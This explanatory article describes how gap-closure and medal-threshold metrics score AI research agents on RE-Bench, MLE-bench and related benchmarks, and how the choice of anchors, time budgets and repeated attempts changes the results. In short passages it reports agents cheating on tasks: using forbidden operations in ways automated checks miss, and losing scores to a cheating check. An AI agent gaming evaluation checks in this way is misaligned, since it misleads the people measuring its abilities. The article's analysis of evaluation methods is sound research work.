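# Gap-closure metrics: how benchmarks score AI research agents against baseline and top human solutions

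## Why raw scores are converted, and how the gap-closed formula works

A gap-closure metric scores an AI agent's result on a task relative to two known results, one from a simple starting solution and one from a strong human solution. An agent that gets halfway from the simple solution's result to the human one scores 50%, whatever the unit of measurement. Researchers use such metrics in benchmarks of AI research agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools for writing code, executing it and reading the output. Four of these benchmarks, RE-Bench, MLE-bench, MLRC-Bench and MLGym, do not all convert their results in the same way, and how far agents appear to lag behind people depends a good deal on the conversion.

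### Tasks and raw scores

A benchmark for AI research agents is a set of machine learning problems that an agent can work on unaided and a program can score. *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) takes its problems from seven competitions at machine learning conferences and workshops. The agent receives a written description of the problem and working starter code, with a simple baseline method, scripts for training and evaluation, and separate data for development and testing. It may edit only the folder that holds the method. On most tasks, it has at most 50 steps and five hours to try out ideas on the development data. The researchers then run its best version on a test set it never saw, so it cannot score well by fitting the answers.

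A raw score is the value of a task's own metric. For image classification, the metric is accuracy, the share of images labeled correctly. For rainfall forecasting, it is the Critical Success Index, the number of correctly forecast rain events divided by the sum of those events, missed events and false alarms. For product recommendation, it is the mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when the right product appears nearer the top of a list. Some tasks in other benchmarks use running time or loss (a measure of prediction error) as the raw score, so lower is better.

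Raw scores from different tasks can't sensibly be averaged. The mean of an accuracy of 0.65 and a running time of 240 seconds is about 120, and the accuracy has almost no effect on it. Averaging is hardly better when the metrics share a range, as accuracy and the Critical Success Index do, both running from 0 to 1. An accuracy of 0.60 is poor on a task where a coin toss gives 0.50, but remarkable where guessing gives 0.01. A gain of 0.05 might take an afternoon's tuning on one task and several years of progress on another, but a plain average counts the two gains as equal.

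*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which proposed Atari video games as a test for general-purpose agents, describes the ideal score conversion as one where equal converted scores on two different games mean that the agent plays both equally well. Every conversion rule in use falls short of this ideal in some way.

### Two anchors and a fraction

Gap closure needs two fixed scores for each task, its anchors. The lower anchor is usually the score of the starter baseline, the simple working solution that comes with the task. The upper anchor is the score of the top human entry in the original competition, or of a reference solution, a strong solution that the benchmark's makers picked and that need not be the best any human has reached. Then

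gap closed = (agent score − baseline score) / (human score − baseline score)

and most benchmarks multiply by 100 to get a percentage. Zero means that the agent did no better than the code it started from, and 100% means that it matched the human solution.

In a hypothetical task measured by accuracy, the baseline scores 0.60, the top human entry 0.80 and the agent 0.65. The agent improves on the baseline by 0.05, out of the 0.20 between the baseline and the top human entry, so it has closed 25% of the gap.

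The agent's result can also be reported as a plain ratio: 0.65 divided by 0.80, or 81% of the human's score. *ResearchGym* (2026) uses this kind of ratio. Unlike the gap scale, it gives credit for the starting point, so an agent that returned the starter code unchanged would get 75% on the plain ratio and 0% on the gap scale.

Now suppose the benchmark's makers had supplied a slightly better baseline, one that scores 0.64. The agent still scores 0.65 and the human 0.80, so the gap closed is now 0.01 out of 0.16, or 6.25%. The same agent's gap-closed score has fallen by three quarters only because the baseline changed.

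The fraction of the gap closed is g = (S − B)/(H − B), where S is the agent's score, B is the baseline score and H is the human score. A small rise d in the baseline lowers g by about d(1 − g)/(H − B), while the same rise in the human score lowers it by about d·g/(H − B). In the original example, raising the baseline by 0.01 lowers g by nearly four percentage points, and raising the human score by 0.01 lowers it by a little over one. The result therefore depends more on how good a baseline the benchmark's makers wrote when an agent has closed less than half the gap, and more on how good the best human was when the agent has closed nearly all of it.

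### What follows from the formula

The formula's main advantage is that its result doesn't depend on the metric's unit or on whether higher or lower scores are better. Converting every score s to a·s + b, for constants a and b with a not zero, leaves the result unchanged because b disappears in the two subtractions and a cancels in the division. Error rate is one minus accuracy, so a is −1 and b is 1. In the invented task, the error rates are 0.40 for the baseline, 0.20 for the human and 0.35 for the agent, which gives −0.05 divided by −0.20, again 25%.

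Rules with a single anchor lack this property. *NatureBench* (2026), whose tasks come from papers in the Nature family of journals, expresses each result as a percentage distance from the best published score. By that rule, the invented agent is 19% short of the human if the metric is accuracy and 75% short if it is error rate. The gap-closed formula gives the same result only when the metric is shifted or rescaled. Taking a logarithm changes the result, and some benchmarks take one. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes a logarithmic scale for AIRS-Bench, a suite of 20 research tasks.

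Gap-closed scores are less reliable when the anchors are close together. The formula divides by H − B, so a smaller gap magnifies random variation in the agent's raw score. If repeated runs of the same agent differ by 0.01 in accuracy, their gap-closed scores differ by 5 percentage points when the anchors are 0.20 apart and by 50 when they are 0.02 apart.

The formula also sets no lower limit on the score, so any limit comes from the metric. Accuracy must lie between 0 and 1, so scores on the invented task can range from −300% to 200%. A loss or a running time can get worse indefinitely, so a score based on either has no lower limit. On a task about making a trained model forget part of its training data, Zhang and colleagues report −94.7% for an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, meaning its result was almost as far below the baseline as the winning human entry's was above it.

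A very bad baseline has the opposite effect and inflates the score, which is harder to spot. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) had agents estimate the redshift of galaxies from images, with access to a specialist model built for the purpose. They measured success by R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for predicting the average every time. Their lower anchor was the language model answering alone, which scored −2.701, and their upper anchor was the specialist model, which scored 0.753. The agents averaged −0.109, which is worse than predicting the average for every galaxy but converts to 75% of the gap closed. On its own, that 75% would make the agents look fairly competent, but in a separate check, 54% of the completed runs failed to beat the trivial score by a set margin.

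The reference can even score below the baseline. In the same study, the specialist model for astronomy questions (the reference) had an accuracy of 0.671, while the language model alone (the baseline) had 0.967. The agents mostly relied on the specialist anyway and averaged 0.685. The formula gives them 95% even though they did worse than the baseline, because it divides a negative change by a negative gap. Wiedmann and colleagues avoid this by defining the measure only where the reference beats the baseline.

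By contrast, results above 100% are legitimate. The top human entry is only the best one submitted before a deadline, so an agent can beat it. In the invented task, an agent with an accuracy of 0.84 would have closed 120% of the gap. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports a best result of 159.4 on a code generation task in AIRS-Bench, where 100 stands for the best published score.

Some benchmark makers avoid open-ended scales by moving the upper anchor. *MLS-Bench* (2026) places the best known method at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves the upper half for results that beat it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) scores agents that train faults such as deception out of small models. It sets the upper anchor at a perfect score, so no result can exceed 100%. However, 100% may be unattainable, and every result looks smaller. If a perfect 1.00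 replaces the human's 0.80 as the upper anchor, the invented agent's score drops from 25% to 12.5%.

### Where the formula came from

Researchers who trained programs to play Atari games faced the problem of incompatible units long before research agents existed, because each game counts points in its own way. *The Arcade Learning Environment* gives the general formula, (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum), and most of its discussion concerns how to choose the minimum and maximum. One option set the minimum at zero and the maximum at the average score of an agent that presses buttons at random. In Freeway, random play scores close to zero, so the minimum and maximum were nearly equal and ordinary scores of 10 to 20 became normalized scores in the thousands. Human scores could also set the range, but according to the paper, people often play without trying to maximize the score.

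Human anchors won all the same. The human-normalized score sets random play at 0 and a human player at 1, and it became standard after DQN, a 2015 learning algorithm, reached human level on many of the games. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses the anchors from that period. Three of its games show how much work the conversion does:

| Game | Random play | Human player | Distance between anchors | Value of one extra point |
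|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 12.0 | 8.3% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 35.3 | 2.8% |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 69,546.4 | 0.0014% |

Pong also shows why the formula subtracts a baseline. An agent that wins as many points as it loses scores 0, which is 0% of the human's score, but it has closed 59% of the gap between random play and the human's score.

Most of the objections to the formula also come from the Atari literature. *GDI* (2021) points out that the human in the formula is far from the best human player, so a score above 100% does not justify calling an agent "superhuman". *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) describes a capped version that sets scores below 0 to 0 and scores above 1 to 1. Capping keeps one extreme score from dominating an average, but it also hides how badly an agent failed. Fixed reference scores also tend to stay in use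 after the test conditions change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) tests agents on altered versions of the games but keeps the human scores from the originals, assuming that the changes would hardly have affected a human expert.

The other precursor comes from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, using a small model supervising a large one as a stand-in. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model directly on correct answers. Their measure, "performance gap recovered", is the gap-closed formula with the small model's score as the lower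 anchor and the score of the large model trained on correct answers as the upper one. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. For predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the usual figure was around 10%.

Later work on the same problem showed weaknesses in the formula. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) includes a pairing in which the weak model scored 0.894 on a commonsense test and the supposed ceiling was 0.891, and the paper prints a dash in place of the recovered gap. For the same pair on school mathematics problems, the anchors were 0.116 and 0.126, so one more correct answer in a thousand would have raised the recovered gap by ten percentage points. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found that differences in the measure across weak models gave no meaningful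 insight, and it uses plain test accuracy instead. This is to be expected, because each weak model has its own lower anchor.

By 2026, performance gap recovered was itself being used to score research agents. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which two human researchers spent seven days tuning known methods for weak-to-strong training and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 97%. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, who give the full account in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose their weak and strong models partly because the gap between them was substantial, a sensible precaution with this formula. Zhang and colleagues cite Burns and colleagues and RE-Bench as the source of the formula in MLRC-Bench, where the upper anchor is again a human result.

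### Rules that do not measure a gap

A threshold rule counts how often an agent reaches a fixed score, such as one that would have earned a bronze medal on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. A rank rule gives the share of human teams the agent would have beaten. A ratio rule divides each agent's raw score by that of the best agent in the comparison, or the reverse when lower scores are better, so it needs no human result.

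## RE-Bench and the scale from starting code to a reference solution

RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark) applies the gap-closed formula to problems that were never part of a competition. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do, released it in 2024. It has seven machine learning tasks, which METR gave to both AI agents and human experts, timing the experts. The starting code for each task scores 0, and METR's reference solution scores 1.

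### Seven tasks and their raw scores

METR intended each task to take a human expert about eight hours. A program does all the scoring. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a later METR paper, list the tasks and their raw scores:

| Task | What it asks for | Raw score |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, without changing what the script does | log(running time) |
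| Optimize a Kernel | Write fast GPU code for a running total over 100 billion inputs | log(running time) |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose word representations are scrambled | log(loss − 1.5) |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a text-prediction model without using division or exponentiation | log(loss − 1.5) |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Use small training runs to predict the best settings for a run at least 50 times larger | Loss at the chosen settings plus the error in the predicted loss |
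| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn a small, old language model into a good chatbot | Share of comparisons won, with another model as judge |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Get GPT-3.5 to solve programming-contest problems | Share of 175 unseen problems solved |

Six of RE-Bench's seven environments concern language modeling, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so a high score is weak evidence of ability in other kinds of research.

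The experts came from the pool of professionals METR hires for its other tests, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. They had eight hours and were told to get the best score they could. They could also use AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues warn may have raised the human scores.

Four of the seven raw scores are logarithms, which affects the final score. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a model card (a developer's summary of a model and its test results), reports that one agent cut the running time of the Optimize LLM Foundry script from 300 seconds to 47. The human reference solution takes 94 seconds. With plain running times, the agent's score would be (300 − 47)/(300 − 94), or 1.23. With logarithms, it is log(300/47)/log(300/94), or 1.60. The card describes the result as double the human score, which matches neither calculation but does match the ratio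 of the running times, since 47 is half of 94. To score 2 on the logarithmic scale, the agent would have needed to cut the running time to about 29 seconds.

On the logarithmic scale, halving the running time always adds 0.60 to the score, whether the script goes from 300 seconds to 150 or from 94 to 47. On the plain scale, the first halving adds 0.73 and the second only 0.23, and a script that took no time would score just 1.46. The logarithmic scale therefore leaves much more room for scores above that of the reference solution.

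Taking the logarithm also lowers the score for partial progress from a broken starting point. Suppose the scrambled model in Fix Embedding had a loss of 11.5, the reference solution reduced it to 2.5 and an agent reached 3.5. The agent has closed 89% of the gap in plain loss but only 70% of the gap in log(loss − 1.5), because its loss is still twice as far from 1.5 as the reference solution's.

### What a score of 1 means

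A score of 1 represents one particular human solution, because there was no winning entry to use instead. Both agents and experts can beat that solution and score above 1, as the 47-second script does.

A contest winner is the best of many entries from competing teams, whereas the RE-Bench reference solutions did not come from a competition. A score of 1 on RE-Bench is therefore probably easier to reach than 100% on a scale with a contest winner at the top, although the formula doesn't guarantee it. Some reference solutions may be close to the best possible and others may leave a lot of room for improvement, so a score of 1.2 could be a small achievement on one task and a large one on another.

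A score of 1 isn't typical of experts either. When Kwa and colleagues needed a pass mark for these tasks, they used the average score of expert runs lasting seven to nine hours rather than the reference solution's score. If the experts' scores are spread evenly around that average, half of those runs fail.

### How the comparison turns on the time budget

*MLGym* (Nathani, Madaan et al., 2025) summarizes the original comparison between agents and experts. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, they scored twice as high as the top agent. The tasks, anchors and formula were the same throughout, so the time budget determines whether agents appear to have overtaken research engineers in 2024 or to have reached only half their score.

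The experts gained more from additional time than the agents did. An agent can read the starter code and try a first change within minutes, while a person may spend much of the first two hours working out what the code does. Gap-closed scores rise with time for both groups, and the experts overtake the agents at around eight hours. Readers therefore need to know the time budget to tell whether a score comes from before or after that point.

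The ratios also depend on where zero is set. In the invented task, with a baseline accuracy of 0.60 and a human accuracy of 0.80, an agent that reaches 0.64 after two hours scores 0.20, and an expert who reaches 0.61 scores 0.05. The agent is ahead by a factor of four, but the factor would be 2.5 with a baseline of 0.59 and seven with a baseline of 0.605. The ratio is least stable when the lower score is close to zero, which is most likely at a short budget, when an expert may have barely improved on the starter code. "Four times" at two hours is therefore less reliable than "twice" at 32 hours, though the baseline doesn't affect which side is ahead.

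How much an expert gets done in an hour also depends on how well they know the code. In a separate test by Kwa and colleagues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintain it. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. If the RE-Bench experts were similarly new to the code, the crossing at eight hours applies to newcomers, and people who had worked on the same code for months would probably have caught up with the agents sooner.

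### Many short attempts or one long one

A 32-hour budget can be split across several attempts. Each expert had a limit of eight hours, so 32 expert hours presumably combine several people's attempts. For agents, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes using 16 separate two-hour attempts and counting only the best one on most tasks, an approach it bases on the original RE-Bench study.

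Taking the best of k attempts helps an unreliable agent a great deal. If a single attempt reaches some score with probability p, and the attempts are independent, at least one of k attempts reaches it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For an agent that matches the reference solution in one attempt out of ten, the best of 16 attempts matches it 81% of the time. If the agent matches it in only one attempt out of twenty, the figure is 56%.

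Splitting 32 hours into 16 two-hour attempts only helps with solutions that an agent can find within two hours. If a good solution takes six hours of connected work, the chance p of finding it in one attempt is zero, and so is the chance of finding it in 16. Splitting therefore suits agents that make quick progress and then get stuck, since each new attempt is another chance at a lucky start. It would suit people badly, because 16 newcomers with two hours each would spend much of the 32 hours reading the same code.

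Counting only the best attempt is defensible on most RE-Bench tasks, because the agent can measure its own score and a user could run it 16 times and keep the best result. On the Scaling Law Experiment, the score stays hidden until the end, so nobody could tell which attempt to keep. For that task, Google DeepMind averages all the attempts instead.

One drawback is that the result can depend on very few runs. Google ran each task 24 times, drew many random samples of 16 from those runs and took the highest score in each sample. If it drew them with replacement, as is usual with this technique, the best of the 24 runs appears in about half of the samples. Taking the maximum also favors any run that cheated successfully. Kwa and colleagues report that models sometimes use the forbidden operations in Restricted Architecture MLM indirectly, in ways that automatic checks miss. They found no meaningful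 effect on their own results, but they average over about eight runs per task, so one successful cheating run affects their score less than it would if they took the maximum.

### Laboratories' use of RE-Bench in 2025 and 2026

Google uses RE-Bench as a safety test. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. A model reaches one of these levels if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. A lower alert threshold is meant to give warning before a model reaches that level. The AI Agent Index, a database hosted at MIT, lists RE-Bench as the autonomy test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did not reach the critical level.

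In November 2025, Google DeepMind ran Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks with the 32-hour budget. It left out the chatbot and Rust tasks because they need internet access. Those are also the two tasks whose raw score is a percentage, which has a fixed maximum, so the average of the remaining five is less constrained at the top. Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on Optimize LLM Foundry and the Scaling Law Experiment, and about the same on the other three.

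Google DeepMind's card of February 2026 reports an average of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newer model ran in Deep Think mode, which gives it more time to reason, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. The 47-second script accounts for only part of the 1.27 average. If the card covers the same five tasks and that script counts as 1.60, the other four tasks average about 1.19. Google DeepMind's May card, *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), has no new RE-Bench score and relies on the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

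Both averages are above the reference solutions, yet Google places both models below its alert threshold, so the threshold must be higher than 1.27. A threshold that high makes some sense, because a reference solution to an eight-hour task is far from the output of a whole research team, and Google DeepMind notes that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do. It argues that a model that scores low on even this narrow part is unlikely to speed up AI research much. This argument works well for low scores, but it is harder to apply to 1.27, which isn't low by the benchmark's own scale. For a score like that, the conclusion depends almost entirely on where Google has put the threshold.

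METR has used the tasks in another way, as part of its measure of "time horizon". This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues combined RE-Bench with 163 other tasks, most of them much shorter, and turned each RE-Bench score into a pass or a fail using the average of the experts' runs. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, an undated web page, collects the pass rates from METR's published logs:

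| Model | Pass rate on RE-Bench tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 25% |
| o3 | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 0% |

The trend is steeply upward but not smooth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than the model it replaced, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than GPT-5. With only seven tasks, differences of a few points mean little, but the rise from 62% to 97% between two successive versions of Claude Opus is large enough to matter. It leaves little room below the 100% maximum, so the pass rate can barely separate Claude Opus 4.6 from any stronger model, even though the underlying scores could keep rising.

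Google reports that Gemini 3 Pro beats the reference solutions on average, but in METR's results it falls short of the average expert in about two-thirds of attempts. Both can be true because Google and METR scored the model differently. Google ran five tasks and mostly kept the best of 16 attempts, while METR's logs cover seven tasks and count every attempt, including failures. Google also compared the model with the reference solutions, whereas METR compared it with experts who had about eight hours.

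## MLE-bench and Kaggle medal thresholds

MLE-bench also grades each attempt as a pass or a fail, but its pass mark comes from a Kaggle leaderboard. An attempt passes if its score would have earned at least a bronze medal in the original contest. OpenAI released the benchmark in October 2024, and research groups were still reporting new results on it in November 2026.

### Seventy-five contests

To build *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started from 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions, dropped those set up by Kaggle's users, which are less carefully vetted, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They kept 75, on problems ranging from sorting photographs to finding ink in scans of ancient scrolls. They rated 22 of these as low complexity, meaning an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, excluding model training time. They rated another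 38 as medium (two to ten hours) and 15 as high.

The agent gets the contest's description and data, and has 24 hours to produce a file of predictions. It gets no starter code, so there is no starter baseline, and a gap-closed score would have no obvious zero point. The agent can use a tool to check whether its file is valid, but not how well it scores. It must train a model to make the predictions and may not look up other people's solutions.

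Kaggle ranks entrants on two leaderboards. The public leaderboard shows scores on part of the test data during the contest, and the private leaderboard uses the rest to decide final places. Chan and colleagues use the private leaderboard because some entrants had tuned their solutions to the public one. They saved a copy of each competition's private leaderboard between May and August 2024, and the grading program calculates where the agent's score would have placed.

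### The medal table

The number of medals depends on how many teams took part:

| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 |
| 250–999 | Top 100 | Top 50 | Top 10, plus one for every 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10, plus one for every 500 teams |

The bronze cutoff is 100th place both in a contest with 250 teams (the top 40%) and in one with 1,000 teams (the top 10%). Between those sizes, the number of medals stays at 100 while the field grows fourfold. An entrant therefore has to beat 60% of the other teams for a bronze in a small contest and 90% in a large one.

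The share of teams that earn gold varies more. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) lists the cutoffs for eight of the contests. The top five of 50 teams (10%) earned gold in a contest on detecting insults, compared with the top 16 of 3,330 (0.5%) in one on telling ships from icebergs. The thresholds are meant to make a medal reflect a similar level of achievement in every contest, which is plausible if big contests attract a lot of casual entries.

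A leaderboard threshold adjusts for how hard a problem is. In one contest on tabular data, gold required an AUC of 0.998, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In a contest to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, gold required a log loss of 0.984, where an uninformative entry scores 1.096 and a perfect one scores 0. A scale running from the uninformative score to the perfect score would put the gold threshold above 99% in the first contest but at only 10% in the second, making the second contest's winners look weak.

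The main metric is the medal rate, the share of attempts that earn any medal, so bronze and gold count the same. Evaluators usually run the agent three times on every contest and average the results.

### What counts as zero

The best agent in 2024 was o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, running in AIDE, a program built for Kaggle contests that searches through a branching tree of candidate solutions. Its medal rate was 16.9%. The other figures that Chan and colleagues report show what happened to the rest of its attempts:

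| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| No valid submission | 17.2% |
| Valid, but not above the median team | 53.4% |
| Above the median, but no medal | 12.5% |
| Bronze | 3.4% |
| Silver | 4.1% |
| Gold | 9.4% |

The first three rows all count as zero, so an agent that finishes one place below bronze gets the same credit as one that crashes and submits nothing. The 16.9% medal rate doesn't show that about four-fifths of o1-preview's failures were valid entries.

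A small difference in score can separate no medal from gold. Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026), in *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*, ran their own system, Praxist, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on all 75 contests. On automated essay scoring, which was scored by agreement with human graders, Claude Code got 0.8312 and no medal, while Praxist got 0.8384 and a gold medal.

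Medals also don't distinguish between scores above the gold threshold. In the contest on chatbot preferences, Claude Code had a log loss of 0.872 and Praxist 0.981, and both earned gold. On a scale where the do-nothing score is 0% and the gold threshold is 100%, Claude Code scored 200% and Praxist 102%. A result as far past gold as Claude Code's might also indicate a problem with the test data, which can't be seen from the medal alone.

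Across the benchmark, Praxist won 60 medals and Claude Code won 55. But on the 70 contests where both have a score, Claude Code did better on 36 and Praxist on 33, with one tie. Claude Code gets zero on the other five contests because it had no accepted score left after a check for serious cheating. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Praxist's advantage comes from more of its results clearing a medal threshold.

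Some researchers therefore add a continuous measure. In *Pro² Agent*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) divide a solution's distance from the bronze threshold by the distance between bronze and the median team. A score of 1 is level with the median, 0 is level with bronze, and a negative score means a medal. On the 22 low-complexity contests, the first solutions from their agent, also called Pro² Agent, averaged −0.57, well past bronze, although only 58% of them earned a medal. A few results far beyond bronze can pull such an average down, a problem that a threshold avoids. *MLE-World* (2026) instead ranks agents by leaderboard percentile, partly because no agent won a medal in nine of its 17 contests.

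### Several attempts at each contest

With eight attempts per contest, o1-preview earned a medal in 34.1% of contests, about double its rate with one. Chan and colleagues calculate this from 16 runs. If c of n runs on a contest earned a medal, the chance that a random choice of k runs includes at least one of them is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. They then average this over the contests.

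The rise is smaller than it may look. If o1-preview had a 16.9% chance of a medal in every contest, at least one of eight attempts would succeed in 77% of contests. The actual figure is less than half of that, so its chances must differ greatly between contests. It medaled fairly reliably in some and almost never in others, where further attempts did little to help. The breakdown by complexity fits this, with medal rates of 34.3% on low-complexity contests, 8.8% on medium and 10.0% on high.

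The 34.1% is also an upper limit on what a user would get from eight attempts, because it assumes the user can tell which attempt is best. As in RE-Bench's Scaling Law Experiment, the final score is hidden, so a user would have to choose using the agent's own validation data. Even within one run, AIDE occasionally chose badly. When GPT-4o ran in AIDE for 100 hours, its medal count occasionally fell from one hour to the next because AIDE had replaced a better solution with a worse one.

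### How far the human comparison holds

Chan and colleagues wanted their results to be comparable with human performance. They note that o1-preview averaged seven gold medals and that Kaggle requires five for the title of Grandmaster. They attach several caveats to this comparison, and in slides for the 2025 ICLR conference they describe comparisons with the human baselines as "not apples-to-apples". The differences favor agents in some respects and people in others.

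In most MLE-bench contests, agents are scored on a different test set from the one used to rank the human entrants. Kaggle often keeps its test data secret after a contest ends, so Chan and colleagues usually set aside about 10% of the public training data as a new test set. This leaves agents with less training data than the original entrants had, which matters most when data is scarce. A contest on segmenting kidney images had eight training samples, and the MLE-bench version holds back three of them.

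The MLE-bench paper reports that the sample submission, a placeholder file that comes with each contest, scores about the same on the old and new test sets, and that gold-level submissions give results consistent with the leaderboard. It says scores should be comparable, "especially on average". These checks answer the worry that the new tests are systematically easier or harder, but scores in a single contest still vary by chance, and medal thresholds are very sensitive to that variation. In a contest on diseased cassava leaves, Claude Code got silver with an accuracy of 0.9010 and Praxist got gold with 0.9021. The rebuilt test set has a couple of thousand images, so the difference is two or three images. Drawing another test set of that size would typically shift either score by about 0.006, several times the difference between them.

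Agents also have newer tools than the original entrants had. Someone who entered a contest on whale calls in 2013 could not download the pretrained models that an agent can use today. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that they rated each contest's complexity from the point of view of an engineer today and may need to update the ratings. But a rating only affects which group a contest belongs to, and the medal threshold for the whale contest still depends on the scores from 2013.

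Two patterns suggest that the newer tools matter a good deal. First, the agents of 2024 won medals in contests from 2013 to 2022 but struggled with later ones, although Chan and colleagues point out that the later contests are often harder as well. Second, over half of o1-preview's medals were gold, as were 49 of Praxist's 60, whereas at most a quarter of the medals on a human leaderboard are gold. An agent about as good as a typical human medalist would win mostly bronze and silver, so the high share of golds suggests that, in some contests, current methods beat nearly all the original entries.

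Human competitors often had weeks or months, while the agent has 24 hours. This disadvantage was probably small for the agents of 2024. Giving GPT-4o 100 hours raised its medal rate only from 8.7% to 11.8%, and it won a large share of its medals in the first couple of hours. Newer agents make use of extra time, so the limit may hold them back more. Human competitors also had better feedback, because Kaggle often lets entrants submit up to five times a day and see a public score each time, while the agent learns only whether its file is valid.

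Some of the 75 contests never awarded medals. Chan and colleagues apply the medal table to them anyway and list this as a caveat, without estimating its effect. It could make the thresholds easier or harder to reach. For example, a contest without medals may have drawn weaker entries, which would make its threshold easier to reach.

A language model may also have read the winners' accounts of how they won. To test for this, Chan and colleagues measured GPT-4o's familiarity with each contest as the average probability it assigned to the words of the contest page and its five most popular discussion posts. They found no correlation between familiarity and performance, which they measured with a gap-style score that used the sample submission as the lower anchor and the gold threshold as the upper one. This choice makes sense because GPT-4o earned a medal in fewer than one attempt in ten, and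 results that are nearly all zero would make a correlation hard to detect. In a second test, they rewrote the contest descriptions to make them hard to recognize, and GPT-4o's medal rate barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%. They say that neither test guarantees anything about later models.

Chan and colleagues also note that only nine people have won medals in 75 Kaggle competitions. A perfect score would therefore be a remarkable feat, but the count doesn't show what medal rate a strong human competitor would get. The nine chose which contests to enter, and the count leaves out the ones where they won nothing. Someone who won medals in 75 of 150 contests would also be counted, with a medal rate of 50%. Chan and colleagues report no timed trial with human experts like METR's, so the benchmark has no human medal rate to compare with the agents'.

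### Medal rates from 2024 to 2026

On the full set of 75 contests, the medal rate has more than quadrupled in two years. Most of the figures below come from a comparison that Chen and colleagues compiled for Pro² Agent in November 2026:

| Date | Agent | Language model | Time limit | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 24 hours | 16.9% |
| June 2025 | ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | 12 hours | 29.3% |
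| September 2025 | InternAgent | DeepSeek-R1 | 12 hours | 36.4% |
| October 2025 | Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 hours | 43.6% |
| December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 hours | 56.4% |
| 2026 | MARS+ | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24 hours | 62.7% |
| 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 12 hours | 65.3% |
| August 2026 | ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview | 24 hours | 70.2% |
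| 2026 | AIBuildAI-2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 hours | 70.7% |
| November 2026 | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 24 hours | 70.7% |
| November 2026 | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 48 hours | 76.0% |

Better language models account for only part of the rise. Four agents that all used Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored between 50.7% and 64.4%, so the program around the model and the hardware it runs on can change the score by about 14 points. Chen and colleagues don't treat the table as a controlled comparison, warning that the entries differ in model, hardware, running time and parallelism. Pro² Agent's mix of medals looks more like a human competitor's than most agents' do. Only 19 of its 57 medals in the 48-hour run were gold, fewer than MARS+ won with a lower medal rate.

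The top agents' scores are too close to rank them. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports 70.22% with a standard error of 1.18 points over three full runs, which implies that a single run typically differs from the average by about two points. Pro² Agent's figures come from one run at each time limit, so its half-point lead over ScienceFlow is not meaningful. Its gain of four medals from the extra 24 hours is more convincing, but a second pair of runs could easily show a smaller gain. Single runs are common because one pass through all 75 contests takes up to 1,800 hours of GPU time.

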